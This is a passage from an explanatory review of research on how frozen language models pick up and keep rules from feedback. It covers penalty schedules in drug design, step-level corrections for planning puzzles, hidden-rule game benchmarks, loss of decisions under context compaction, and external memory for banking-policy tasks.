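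For the site-plan assistant, "move the garage 1.2 metres west" is like the pair of clashing cells, and "every building must stand 3 metres from every boundary" is like the general sentence. Once a program stores the general rule, a solver can apply it to every later plan, whether or not the language model would have retained it.

### PharmAgent: penalties that grow

LlmAcq suits rules that are either met or broken. In drug design, the limits are known from the start, but a change that improves one property often worsens another. *PharmAgent* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) wraps a frozen model, MiniMax-M3, in a program that increases the penalty for a violation the longer it persists.

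In each round the model proposes up to five molecules, and other software predicts their properties. The program then scores each molecule x by

L(x) = f(x) − Σ λᵢ vᵢ(x) − (ρ/2) Σ vᵢ(x)²

Here f(x) measures how well the molecule does its main job, and vᵢ(x) is the amount by which it breaks constraint i, or zero if it complies. The weight λᵢ belongs to that constraint, and ρ is a general penalty. The program keeps the best new molecule if it scores higher than the current one under the same weights. Writing x̄ for the molecule it keeps, it then updates

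λᵢ ← λᵢ + ρ vᵢ(x̄)

and multiplies ρ by 1.5, up to a maximum of 100, if x̄ breaks any constraint. The weights start at 0 and ρ at 1.

Suppose the search keeps a molecule that exceeds one limit by 0.2 for three rounds. The weight rises to 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.95, and ρ reaches 3.375. The penalty for the violation rises from 0.02 in the first round to 0.95 × 0.2 + 1.6875 × 0.04, or about 0.26. The molecule would now rank below a compliant one that scores 0.2 points lower on the main objective, which it would have beaten in the first round.

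The prompt shows the model current measurements and accumulated weights in separate blocks. A molecule may satisfy a limit while the weight for that limit remains high, which shows the model that earlier molecules kept breaking the limit.

Shao and colleagues tested PharmAgent on five tasks with seven constraints and at most 1,000 evaluations per run. Their main measure is the best score so far among fully compliant molecules, averaged over the run. PharmAgent scored 0.71 and the best rival 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of 0.14 to 0.36. Without the growing penalties, PharmAgent scored 0.48, but its performance on the main goal, ignoring compliance, fell by only 1 per cent. The penalties seem to help mainly with compliance, though Shao and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison.

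The experiment can't show how much the model learned from reading the weights, because the same weights also decide which molecules the program keeps. Removing retrieved examples of known chemical modifications from the prompt lowered the score to 0.41, more than removing the penalties did. All the properties were predicted, so a compliant molecule might still fail in a laboratory.

### How much history to show

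Even well-chosen feedback takes up limited space in the context. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) examined how much feedback to show a model. In their experiments, a frozen model repeatedly rewrites a program or prompt after reading records of how that program or prompt performed.

One experiment varied the length of each record, using programs that play eight Atari games. One version of the loop revised the program after every move, and the other after 25 to 400 moves. Longer records worked better in four games and single moves in the other four. Longer records may help in games such as Space Invaders, where a move can have delayed consequences.

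Next they varied the number of past trials, showing the model 1, 3 or 5 solved or failed questions before each revision of a prompt. On held-out questions from eight reasoning tasks, one trial was best in three tasks and three trials in another three. Five trials was best in only two, although every version made 15 revisions and the five-trial version therefore saw five times as many trials as the one-trial version. With larger batches, progress was often faster at first but then stalled. There were only three runs per setting, so many of the differences could be chance. Both experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

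A later experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to rewrite the code of an agent that works in a computer terminal. Here Nie and colleagues fixed the total size of the context, which is approximately

C ≈ c_code + B × (c_task + c_step × L)

where B is the number of trials, L the number of steps shown from each, and the three costs are the tokens taken up by the agent's code, by each task's description and by each logged step. Showing more trials therefore leaves less room for each. On one benchmark the best compromise was to give the steps of a trial about two-thirds as many tokens as its task description. The same fraction, applied to a second benchmark of software tasks, came within 0.8 percentage points of the best tested setting at all five context sizes. In the opposite direction the rule was less reliable, and at one size it scored 44 per cent when a longer record scored 63. Showing the longest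 possible record was best in only 2 of the 10 comparisons.

These experiments measured general performance instead of compliance with a rule, and did not vary the content of the feedback. They are a reason to test several amounts of history on held-out problems before assuming that more is better.

### Choosing what to send back

Feedback that says only pass or fail is the easiest to produce, and it can't name the wrong rule. It is enough when new attempts often pass. When they don't, and nobody can explain why, a program that picks each proposal to halve the remaining candidates will make better use of the feedback than a model that guesses.

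Naming the rule takes more work, since a person or a program has to identify it, but it helps whenever the rule will apply again. The Sudoku experiments support stating the rule in general terms, and the film task suggests saying what the answer must satisfy instead of what it lacks. If a language model extracts the rule names from free text, a wrong name can distort every later answer. When an expert is available, it is better to ask them to confirm the rule, because that takes one question, whereas TRACE needs several further proposals.

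Stating the size of a violation helps most with numerical limits, though in Vyas and Stoev's DNA task the model needed fewer attempts when the feedback also traced the error to its input. A correction finishes the current task fastest, but someone must already know a right answer. The officer can combine all of these in one note: "Every building in this town must stand at least 3 metres from every boundary. The garage stands at 1.8 metres, so move it at least 1.2 metres west."

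The builder also has to decide whether to state the rule in the prompt, enforce it with a solver or filter, or apply growing penalties for breaking it. Leaving it in the prompt needs no extra components and may be enough for a few rules and a strong model. A solver or filter is safer for legal limits because it can exclude every plan that breaks them. Growing penalties suit properties that trade off against each other, or a search that starts far from any compliant answer. However, a design that breaks a rule can still be chosen if its other qualities outweigh the penalty, so a system that uses penalties for a legal limit needs a final check that rejects any design that still breaks the limit.

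## Carrying a constraint over to new problems

Feedback on a few dozen problems can make a frozen model break a constraint less often on problems that received no feedback. The best evidence comes from planning puzzles, where a program can check every move. It is harder to tell how widely the improvement applies, because when all the test problems are set in the same place, a correction can help on every one just by describing that place.

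### Localized In-Context Learning

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, gave frozen models a map of a small grid and asked for a route from one cell to another. The models' routes often went through walls shown on the map. Localized In-Context Learning, or L-ICL, collects corrections for such errors on training problems and keeps them in the prompt for later problems.

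The prompt contains an unfinished computer program, which names each function and describes its purpose but omits its code. The model has to write out what the program would print, including the result of every function call. One function, `get_applicable_actions`, should return the legal moves from the current cell. Because the model writes down each step, a simulator can locate the one that went wrong. The method runs as follows:

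1. The model writes a trace, or step-by-step record, for each of ten training problems.
2. The simulator follows each plan from the start and stops at the first illegal move.
3. The simulator calculates which moves were legal at that point.
4. A program adds the right answer to the prompt as a one-step example, unless the prompt already has one for that position.
5. The model starts on the next ten problems with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the training problems run out.
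6. The prompt then stays fixed, and the model solves new problems in one call each, without a verifier.

Suppose a plan's first illegal move is east from cell (3,4), which has walls to the east and west. L-ICL adds the call `get_applicable_actions((3,4))` and the answer `['move_north', 'move_south']` to the prompt. It corrects only the first illegal move because a plan that has passed through a wall no longer has a meaningful position, so later errors may just result from the first.

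In most of the puzzles, the simulator can add a second correction per problem, for the first legal move that is not on a shortest route. These corrections teach the model something about routes as well as walls.

### Results on held-out problems

The main test used DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024, with 60 training problems and 100 held-out problems for each kind of puzzle. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target and can't pull it. In BlocksWorld, the model rearranges five stacked blocks and may move a block only if nothing is on top of it. The table shows the percentage of held-out plans with no illegal moves, and the last column shows the percentage that also reached the goal.

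| Puzzle | Instructions only | Best rival method | L-ICL format, no corrections | L-ICL with corrections | With corrections, goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid, two rooms | 16 | 59 | 40 | 89 | 89 |
| 10×10 maze | 3 | 7 | 20 | 40 | 21 |
| Sokoban layout, no box | 15 | 25 | 21 | 63 | 49 |
| Sokoban, one box | 1 | 36 | 19 | 46 | 20 |
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 51 | 50 | 68 | 66 |

On the 8×8 grid, the corrections account for 49 points of the rise from 16 to 89 per cent valid plans, far more than chance could explain. The unfinished-program format, which includes a few worked examples, had already reached 40 per cent without corrections. If a route takes ten steps and each has the same independent chance of being legal, 40 per cent valid plans means that 8.8 per cent of steps are illegal, and 89 per cent means that 1.2 per cent are. Even at 1.2 per cent, about 30 per cent of 30-step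 routes would contain an illegal move, which partly explains the lower scores on puzzles with longer routes.

One rival method showed the model where its plan for the test problem had failed and let it revise the plan once. With this method, the model produced valid plans for 55 per cent of the 8×8 problems, so stored corrections from other problems worked better than one round of feedback on the problem itself.

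Another competing method put complete solutions to earlier problems in the prompt. About 2,000 characters of one-step corrections worked far better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions, which produced valid plans only 21 per cent of the time on the 8×8 grid. Most of a complete solution consists of steps the model would have got right anyway. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to complete solutions. They did not use the unfinished-program format, and the program chose them by the distance between start and goal, so many may have come from the wrong part of the grid.

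That format is not essential. Kumar and Cohen also wrote the corrections as plain sentences and added them to an ordinary prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of valid plans in the maze rose from 26 to 63 per cent with a map in the prompt, and from 4 to 55 per cent without one.

### A general rule or a list of walls

All the training and test problems for the 10×10 maze share one layout and differ only in their start and goal. For the 8×8 grid, Kumar and Cohen describe a doorway that moves between problems, but their list of data files gives a single layout, so the doorway probably stays in one place. When the layout is fixed, the legal moves from a given cell, such as (3,4), are the same in every problem. Sixty training problems can supply the legal moves for up to 60 of the maze's cells, and the maze has at most 100. A model could therefore avoid many walls by looking up the legal moves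 for its current cell.

Results without a map show that the corrections can work as such a list. The sample prompt for this condition gives a start and a goal but no walls, although a general description elsewhere in the paper mentions walls listed as text. If the sample is typical, nearly all the model's information about the walls came from the corrections and the few worked examples. DeepSeek V3's share of valid plans rose from 7 to 57 per cent in the maze and from 19 to 73 per cent on the 8×8 grid.

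The choice of cells in the list also mattered. Without a map, 32 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's plans in the maze were valid when the corrections came from its own errors, but only 8 per cent were valid when correct examples came from randomly chosen positions. With a map, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In that case, the examples may have helped mainly by showing the model how to read the map, regardless of which positions they came from.

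In the site-plan example, a note about a pipe buried under plot 14 would likewise improve every later drawing of that plot but no drawings of plot 15. Testing whether a model has learned the 3-metre rule therefore requires new plots as well as new buildings.

BlocksWorld comes closest to such a test, because it has no walls to list. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, and 60 training problems can supply corrections for at most 60 of them. The model must usually apply the rule about clear blocks to an arrangement that no correction describes. Valid plans rose from 50 to 68 per cent, a smaller gain than in any of the four puzzles with walls. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the gain is about 5 to 31 percentage points. The prompt already stated how to stack and unstack blocks, so the corrections probably helped the model apply a rule it had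 been given.

Kumar and Cohen also used corrections from the 10×10 maze on 15×15 mazes. Success rose from 9 per cent without corrections to 31 per cent after 60 training problems and 49 per cent after 120. They suggest that the examples teach types of constraint, for instance that a cell with walls to the east and west allows only moves north and south. This is possible, but in a maze with a different layout the entry for (3,4) would often be false, and the model would have to learn the type of constraint from it while disregarding its claim about that cell. The name of the data file for the larger mazes includes "10x10Cutout", so they may contain part of the smaller layout, in which case much of the old list would still be true. Generating a new maze for every test problem would settle whether the model had learned types of constraint.

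Preliminary tests applied corrections from one kind of puzzle to another, for example between the 8×8 grid and the maze. Corrections about staying inside the boundary helped on the new puzzle, but corrections about particular walls did not.

Corrections also carried over between models. With a map and DeepSeek V3's corrections in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced valid maze plans 68 per cent of the time, at least as good as the 57 to 59 per cent it reached with its own corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 90 per cent with the same prompt. Kumar and Cohen did not test these models on that prompt without the corrections, so the figures don't measure how much the corrections helped. They do suggest that a builder who replaces the model can keep the corrections.

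### Wrong corrections

Feedback is sometimes wrong. To test how much this matters, Kumar and Cohen corrupted a share of the corrections by adding an illegal move, removing a legal one, or swapping one move for another. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a map, then planned routes through a maze.

| Source of the corrections | Valid plans | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 57% | 55% |
| Simulator, 10% corrupted | 51% | 48% |
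| Simulator, 20% corrupted | 47% | 46% |
| Simulator, 50% corrupted | 36% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 35% |

The decline is gradual, but the corruption was mild. Each correction lists which of four directions are open, and a corrupted one is wrong about only one or two of them. If the three kinds of error were equally common, five-sixths of these facts would still be true when half the corrections were corrupted. By contrast, a correction that gives only a setback figure has nothing true to rely on if that figure is wrong.

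The last row is a reason not to let a model write the corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger model that could see the whole map, and a simulator had already identified the wrong step for it, but its corrections worked no better than the half-corrupted ones.

### Legal plans that miss the goal

A plan can obey every rule and still fail. On the 8×8 grid, every valid plan reached its goal, but in Sokoban with one box, 46 per cent of plans were valid and only 20 per cent succeeded. Pushing a box into a corner is legal but makes the puzzle unsolvable, and the model can't learn this from a one-step example that lists the push as legal. The second type of correction, which lists the moves on a shortest route, did not eliminate the difference between the shares of valid and successful plans either.

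The gap between following the rules and reaching the goal depends on the model as well as the puzzle. In the 10×10 maze with a map, about half of DeepSeek V3's valid plans reached the goal, compared with nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A builder who measures only violations could therefore choose an assistant that draws legal plots without a usable garage.

### Learning from play without stated rules

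L-ICL gives the model the right answer for each failed step. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether a record of recent play could replace stated rules. It used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, and four games: Sokoban, Minesweeper, 2048 (sliding and merging numbered tiles) and FrozenLake (crossing ice without falling into a hole). The prompt always contained the current picture. Some versions added the last two or four moves and what the model had seen before each, and others added both the recent moves and the rules.

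Showing recent moves without the rules worked much better than showing only the current picture. In 2048 and FrozenLake, it worked nearly as well as showing recent moves with the rules, and in Minesweeper it worked better. Sokoban remained clearly harder without the rules. A bad push often does no visible harm until much later, so a record of four moves will rarely contain both the mistake and its consequence.

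But Meng and colleagues trained the weights by reinforcement learning under all three conditions and compared the rewards during training, so they did not test a frozen model. The model may have stored the rules in its weights and used the recent moves only to keep track of the game. Its earlier training text probably also described all four games. The experiment shows that a short record of play contains useful information, but not that a frozen model could work out an unfamiliar rule from it.

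### Inferring a king's tastes

*Learn2Play Bench*, published in October 2026, tests whether frozen models can carry a constraint over to new problems. It consists of 20 text games with invented rules that the player must discover over repeated episodes. In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same.

In a game called Poisoner, the player serves a king one dish at each of three banquets and sees only whether he accepts it. Each menu has eight dishes that vary in eight features. In the version the agents played, the king accepts a dish only if it is spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. Sourness, saltiness and temperature don't matter. The menus change every time, and each contains a dish that meets four of the five conditions, so a player with an incomplete rule can easily choose wrongly.

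If each feature has two values, and the king may want one, want the other or not care, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Any given dish satisfies 256 of them, because each of its features must be either what the king wants or irrelevant. Rejecting the first dish therefore excludes only those 256 rules, whereas accepting it excludes all the others. A player who knows this should change one feature at a time after the first success. Five episodes provide 15 verdicts, and the player needs at least 13 to be certain of identifying the rule. The player can choose acceptable dishes before then, since any dish that satisfies all the remaining rules is safe.

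The table shows scores over five episodes, where 100 means the king accepted all three dishes. The models used OpenCode, a program that lets them run commands and keep notes in files. "Best episode" is the average of the highest scores from each of three runs. The last column is the average score for the last two episodes minus the average for the first two.

| Player | Best episode | Average | Change |
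|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 73.4 | +44.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 71.2 | +55.5 |
| Best human player | 100 | 66.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 62.2 | +61.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 55.5 | +66.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7 | 55.5 | +44.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0 | 51.2 | +44.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 66.7 | 46.7 | +11.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.7 | 46.6 | +27.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | +44.3 |
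| GPT-6 Astra | 55.3 | 28.8 | +33.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 33.3 | 22.1 | −5.7 |

Ten of the eleven models improved on menus they had not seen, with only acceptances and rejections as feedback. The ranking of the models is not very reliable, because three runs of the same model often differed widely. Claude Opus 5 averaged 68.9 with Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running agents, instead of OpenCode.

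The logs show why some runs improved and others didn't. In one run, Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes and concluded that sourness was irrelevant. It ruled out temperature in the next episode, then tested saltiness. In another run, GPT-5 Mini saved a note to serve the dish at the same position on every menu. It followed the note for three episodes, even though the king had both accepted and rejected dishes at that position.

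Finding a rule doesn't guarantee applying it correctly. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) used a hidden-rule game in which a program that chose its questions well found the true rule after about five questions. When a model then had to classify new cases using the information in its context, it scored 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What the agents' notes contribute

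*Learn2Play Bench* also compares ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next while the model stays the same. The table gives average scores in Poisoner.

| What the next episode's prompt contains | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier episodes | 19.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Full record of earlier play | 55.5 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Short written lessons (Reflexion) | 59.9 | 57.8 | 22.3 |
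| A prompt rewritten after each episode (EvoTest) | 31.1 | 37.9 | 15.5 |
| Reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 17.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Workflows from successful episodes (AWM) | 19.8 | 6.6 | 8.9 |

The first row is the control without feedback. All three models did much better with a full record, so what they read about earlier menus must have helped them with new ones. The two stronger models did at least as well with their own short lessons as with the full record, but GPT-5 Mini gained little from its lessons. AWM stores information only from successful episodes, and it had few of them. Each figure comes from three runs, so only the large differences are worth considering.

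Across all 20 games and the same three models, the full record had the highest average score, 44.5, compared with 43.7 for EvoTest, 41.2 for Reflexion and 33.0 with no memory. One argument for full records is that a note can turn a single failure into a general prohibition, as in the gem-fusion case, while the original evidence lets the model revise its conclusion. The small lead over EvoTest does not strongly support that argument. The full record also used about 3.5 million tokens per episode with Claude Opus 5, nearly seven times as many as Reflexion.

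OpenCode lets the model choose what to write down, which helped only capable models. Over the 20 games, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 averaged higher scores with OpenCode than with any of the fixed methods. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 with OpenCode and 37.3 with a full record that it did not have to manage.

### Repeated and changing games

To distinguish learning a rule from remembering a case, *Learn2Play Bench* has a second version of the changing games in which every episode repeats the same situation. The table shows how many points per episode the models gained over ten episodes.

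| Model, with OpenCode | Same situation each time | New situation each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation repeated but was among the slowest when it changed. With the change, Claude Opus 5 kept about 86 per cent of its rate of improvement, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept about 46 per cent. A tester who used only repeated cases would have chosen Claude Sonnet 5, the wrong model for new work. Without memory, Claude Opus 5 did not improve, whether the situation repeated or changed.

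A game called SynergyCorp shows the difference in a single episode. The player has 30 actions to please a series of bosses whose preferences depend on what is on their desks. By the tenth episode, Claude Opus 5 had learned which objects signaled which preferences, and it earned the maximum of 137 points by looking at each new desk. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent one action testing each boss and scored 84, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested several actions on each and scored 67.

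Human scores offer a rough comparison. Between 21 and 30 students played each game. The top student's peak score in each game averaged 84.3 across the 20 games, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode, but the 84.3 combines a different winner for every game. The average over all the students was 43.6, lower than ten of the eleven models.

### When later problems are easier

Haunted Inn is the game most like a planning regulation. The player assigns guests to eight rooms under three hidden taboos. If three or more actors stay at the inn, all their rooms become haunted. If an actor is next to a scholar, both their rooms become haunted. A guest with a lantern may not have the room with the mirror. Panic spreads from a haunted room through neighbouring occupied rooms until it reaches an empty one.

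Scores in this game rose by 62 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50 for GPT-6 Astra between the first two episodes and the last two. But Kimi K3 also gained 50 points with no memory of earlier episodes. Some later groups of guests must have been easier to place, so the rise alone doesn't show that the models learned the taboos. In Poisoner, however, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored lower in later episodes when they had no memory. A test with changing problems therefore needs a run without feedback on the same sequence, because otherwise easier problems at the end will look like learning.

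The logs are better evidence. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote down two of the taboos correctly but then gave each guest the first room that seemed safe, which left no safe room for the last actor. In the next episode, it kept some rooms in reserve. A site-plan assistant could fail the same way if it placed the garage a lawful 3 metres from the boundary but left no lawful position for the shed.

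## Keeping regulations and policies across sessions

A frozen model loses a regulation it picked up from feedback when the session ends. It sometimes loses the regulation earlier, during a long session, because its context has a maximum length. An external memory can restore the regulation if it stores a usable note and returns that note when the model needs it.

### What compaction removes

When a conversation approaches the maximum length, many systems replace its older part with a summary, which is called *compaction*. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested how many project decisions survive repeated compaction. They spread 20 decisions over a conversation of 88 turns. Each decision came up once and differed from the usual choice, such as a limit of seven retries where programmers normally allow three. The model summarised the conversation, then condensed that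 summary in two further rounds as work continued. On average over five runs, 91 per cent of the decisions survived the first round, 62 per cent the second and 46 per cent the third, by which point the text was a thirty-first of its original length.

According to Zahn and Chana, the model continued with full confidence but reverted to the usual choices. That makes the loss hard to notice. If a summary drops a local setback of 3.7 metres, the site-plan assistant will probably return to a common figure such as 3 metres, and its drawings will look normal.

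Lost facts were easier to detect in another test, where Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length. It then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 12. But the missing facts were discovered only by asking about them, and users don't ask an assistant about every local rule before each drawing.

The size of the loss is uncertain. When Zahn and Chana repeated the test on four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25 per cent of the questions after twofold compression and none after fivefold, tenfold or twentyfold compression. Claude had earlier answered 40 per cent after thirty-sevenfold compression. Heavier compression shouldn't preserve more, so the results must depend heavily on details of the test. The loss clearly came from the summary, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered at least 99 per cent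 of such questions when the context held up to 7,000 facts in full. A builder can avoid the problem by keeping regulations in a separate block that the program copies unchanged into every context.

### How an external memory works

A separate block is enough for a handful of rules in one project. For many rules, or many users, the system needs a store that it can search. The memory in *Learning on the Job*, a product called Spark, works like this:

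1. After a task ends, the agent rereads the conversation together with the feedback and writes a note. The note has a title, a rule and a question that a later agent might ask.
2. The memory server rejects harmful or worthless notes, merges duplicates and stores the rest.
3. In a later session, the agent searches the store with a description of its new task. The server ranks the notes by relevance and by how useful agents have found them.
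4. The best matches enter the context, and the agent acts with them in view.

Let w be the probability that the store contains the right rule, r the probability that the search returns it if it is there, and a the probability that the model applies it once it is in the context. The memory then produces compliance with probability

w × r × a

For a rule to carry over to a later session, the system must save it and retrieve it, and the model must then follow it. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have, all three succeed only about 73 per cent of the time. To find the weak step, a tester can look for the rule in the store, then look for it in the context of a failed task, and finally paste it into the prompt by hand to see whether the model follows it.

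Suppose the planning officer who rejected the garage works for a town called Northfield. The assistant could write any of these notes:

| Note | A shed near the northern boundary, in Northfield | A garage in the next town, where the minimum is 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| "In Northfield, every building must stand at least 3 metres from every plot boundary." | Gives the right rule | Doesn't apply |
| "In Northfield, keep garages 3 metres from the eastern boundary." | Misses the rule | Doesn't apply |
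| "Keep every building 3 metres from every boundary." | Gives the right rule | Wastes a metre of land |

The second note is too narrow because it includes incidental details of the rejected plan. The third is too broad, and in a town with a 4-metre minimum it would lead to illegal drawings. Copying the officer's comment word for word can also fail, because "every building in this town" is clear on the rejected plan but doesn't identify the town in a new session. The date and the officer's name belong in the note too, so that someone can withdraw the note when the council changes the rule.

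Even good notes can be hard to retrieve when they are nearly identical. If the assistant works in fifty towns, its store will hold fifty setback notes that differ only in a name and a number. Many systems search by turning each text into a list of numbers and choosing the closest match. Zahn and Chana tried this on 40 documents, grouped so that those in each group were almost identical, and the right document came first only 20 per cent of the time. When the program also matched exact keys, the right document came first every time. For regulations, the key could be the town and the type of rule.

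Key lookup can fail when a question is oddly phrased. In a separate test of such questions, the language model that turned them into keys succeeded only 80 per cent of the time. A lookup also returns only what is requested, and an assistant with no information that a rule exists won't request it. It is therefore safer for the program to load all of a town's rules into the prompt at the start of each job there, if they fit.

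### Banking policies

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this kind of memory on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The rules for the tasks were spread across about 700 policy documents, which the agent could search. Another language model played the customer. A task counted as solved if the bank's database ended in exactly the right state.

The agent went through all the tasks four times. In the first condition, it had the policy documents but no memory. In the second, it also had a memory, initially empty, and learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. In the third, it also received a correction after each failure, which gave the full sequence of actions that would have solved the task.

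| Condition | Mistral Large, average success | Mistral Large, tasks solved at least once | Claude Sonnet 5, average success | Claude Sonnet 5, tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 | 24.8% | 40 |
| Memory, bare verdict | 10.3% | 16 | – | – |
| Memory, correction | 17.0% | 32 | 39.7% | 62 |

For Mistral Large, average success rose to 1.6 times the baseline with verdicts and to 2.6 times with corrections. These averages include the first pass, when the memory held no notes about the current task. By the fourth pass, Mistral Large solved 23 tasks with corrections and 7 without memory.

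Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and 5 with verdicts. Some of these successes are luck, because four more attempts without memory would probably have solved a few of the 84 too. The published results for each task show that 3 of the 22 successes came on the first pass, before the agent had received a correction for that task. The agent solved 13 of the 22 tasks in only one of the four passes.

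After solving a task, the agent solved it again on the next pass 65 per cent of the time with corrections and 88 per cent with only verdicts. This may be because an agent with only verdicts can store only solutions it found itself, which it can probably repeat.

#### A learned policy or a stored answer

Because the tasks were repeated, the memory may have merely stored answers. Tablan and colleagues argue that it didn't, since the simulated customer phrased each request differently and the notes described situations instead of naming tasks. The notes also helped a model that hadn't written them. Mistral Large solved 28.9 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5's finished notes, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31.4 per cent with Mistral Large's.

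That last argument is weak, because both models faced the same 97 tasks and a stored answer would have helped the second model just as much. After a correction, the agent also had to copy the decisive actions word for word, and a program rejected any note that left out an important value.

The order of the tasks allows a better test. The agent attempted all 97 once before repeating any, so when it reached the later tasks, its memory already held notes from most of the earlier ones. If those notes had contained generally useful policies, the agent should have done better than the baseline on its first attempts. On the first pass, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 and 22. These differences could easily be due to chance. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule, which would leave little to carry over.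 The experiment is therefore good evidence that notes help when a request recurs, but it provides almost no evidence that a policy learned on one request helps with a different one.

The first-pass results do rule out the possibility that the memory agents did better because their extra tools and a reminder to check their notes before acting made them more careful. That would have helped them from the start, but they did no better on the first pass.

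All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They ran each condition only once, and their feedback was never wrong, late or missing, though in a real bank it sometimes would be. They released their data and test program, so outsiders can examine the 22 tasks one by one.

### Growing lists of exceptions

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, designed a test that an agent can't pass by storing answers. The agent writes programs that count records, such as the flights on employees' expense claims. One rule excludes flights in "review queue B8", with Lufthansa given as an example. The queue stands for the founding airlines of Star Alliance, but the agent isn't told this. During practice, the agent learns from feedback that Thai Airways belongs in the queue and ITA Airways doesn't. The test includes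 founding members absent from the feedback, such as United Airlines, and airlines that don't belong in the queue.

There are 20 sequences of four such rules, and each new rule adds to the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues included a rule only if the model knew which names belonged to the group but did not guess the group from the example alone. The agent therefore had the necessary knowledge in its weights but could learn which group to use only from the feedback.

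The experiment compared six methods that let a frozen model write and revise its own notes. As a reference, the model was also given the full record of its practice without any notes. For test inputs with unfamiliar names, the table shows the percentage that the agent's program counted correctly. GPT-6-Sol is the stronger of the two models. The "lesson" is fixed advice, discussed below, that the agent saw whenever it revised its notes.

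| Method | GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna, with lesson | GPT-6-Sol | GPT-6-Sol, with lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| Full record of practice | 13 | 44 | 49 | 71 |
| ACE (edits a list of strategies) | 8 | 46 | 59 | 68 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (rewrites a cheat sheet) | 8 | 43 | 60 | 70 |
| GEPA (rewrites the main prompt) | 3 | 39 | 37 | 48 |
| EvoSkill (collects skills as code) | 1 | 7 | 35 | 52 |
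| ReasoningBank (retrieves reasoning advice) | 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Training-Free GRPO (compares groups of attempts) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With GPT-6-Luna and no lesson, no method found many of the general rules. A typical ACE note listed Lufthansa and Thai Airways as members and ITA Airways as a non-member, and included an instruction to go by the airline's exact name. The note was accurate but too narrow, like the one about garages and eastern boundaries. ACE wrote another such list for each new rule. These lists were enough for it to pass 95 per cent of the practice levels.

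GPT-6-Sol often found the general rule, at least when ACE or Dynamic Cheatsheet managed its notes. With those two methods, 58 per cent of its notes named the group or listed its members, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-6-Luna. Writing the general rule was much harder than applying it. When a note named the group or listed its members, the resulting program usually worked, excluding 89 per cent of the unseen members and keeping 93 per cent of the names that didn't belong.

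Training-Free GRPO failed because it draws lessons only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. No group included both, so its memory stayed empty with both models. ReasoningBank stored general advice about looking for the category behind an example. Its agents then excluded far too much, and with GPT-6-Luna they kept only about half of the names that should have stayed.

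#### What the lesson added

The lesson had two parts: a convention that every label stands for a well-known named group consistent with the corrections, and a procedure of deciding on a group, writing it down and applying it to every name. Qiu and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-6-Luna. Over all test inputs, including those without unfamiliar names, ACE scored 52.5 per cent without the lesson, 55.0 per cent with the procedure alone and 71.5 per cent with the convention alone. Telling the agent what sort of rule to look for therefore helped much more than telling it to generalise.

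The convention is a generous hint, however. Without it, an agent could reasonably record only what it knew, because two members and one non-member are consistent with many groups. To test whether caution explained the lists, Qiu and colleagues revealed a third member after the first practice attempt, so that a list of two would fail again. ACE added the new name, but its programs excluded the remaining unseen member only 9.5 per cent of the time. With the full record of practice in the prompt, the same model's rate rose from 19.5 to 42.0 per cent. The full record included evidence that lists kept failing, which was missing from the notes.

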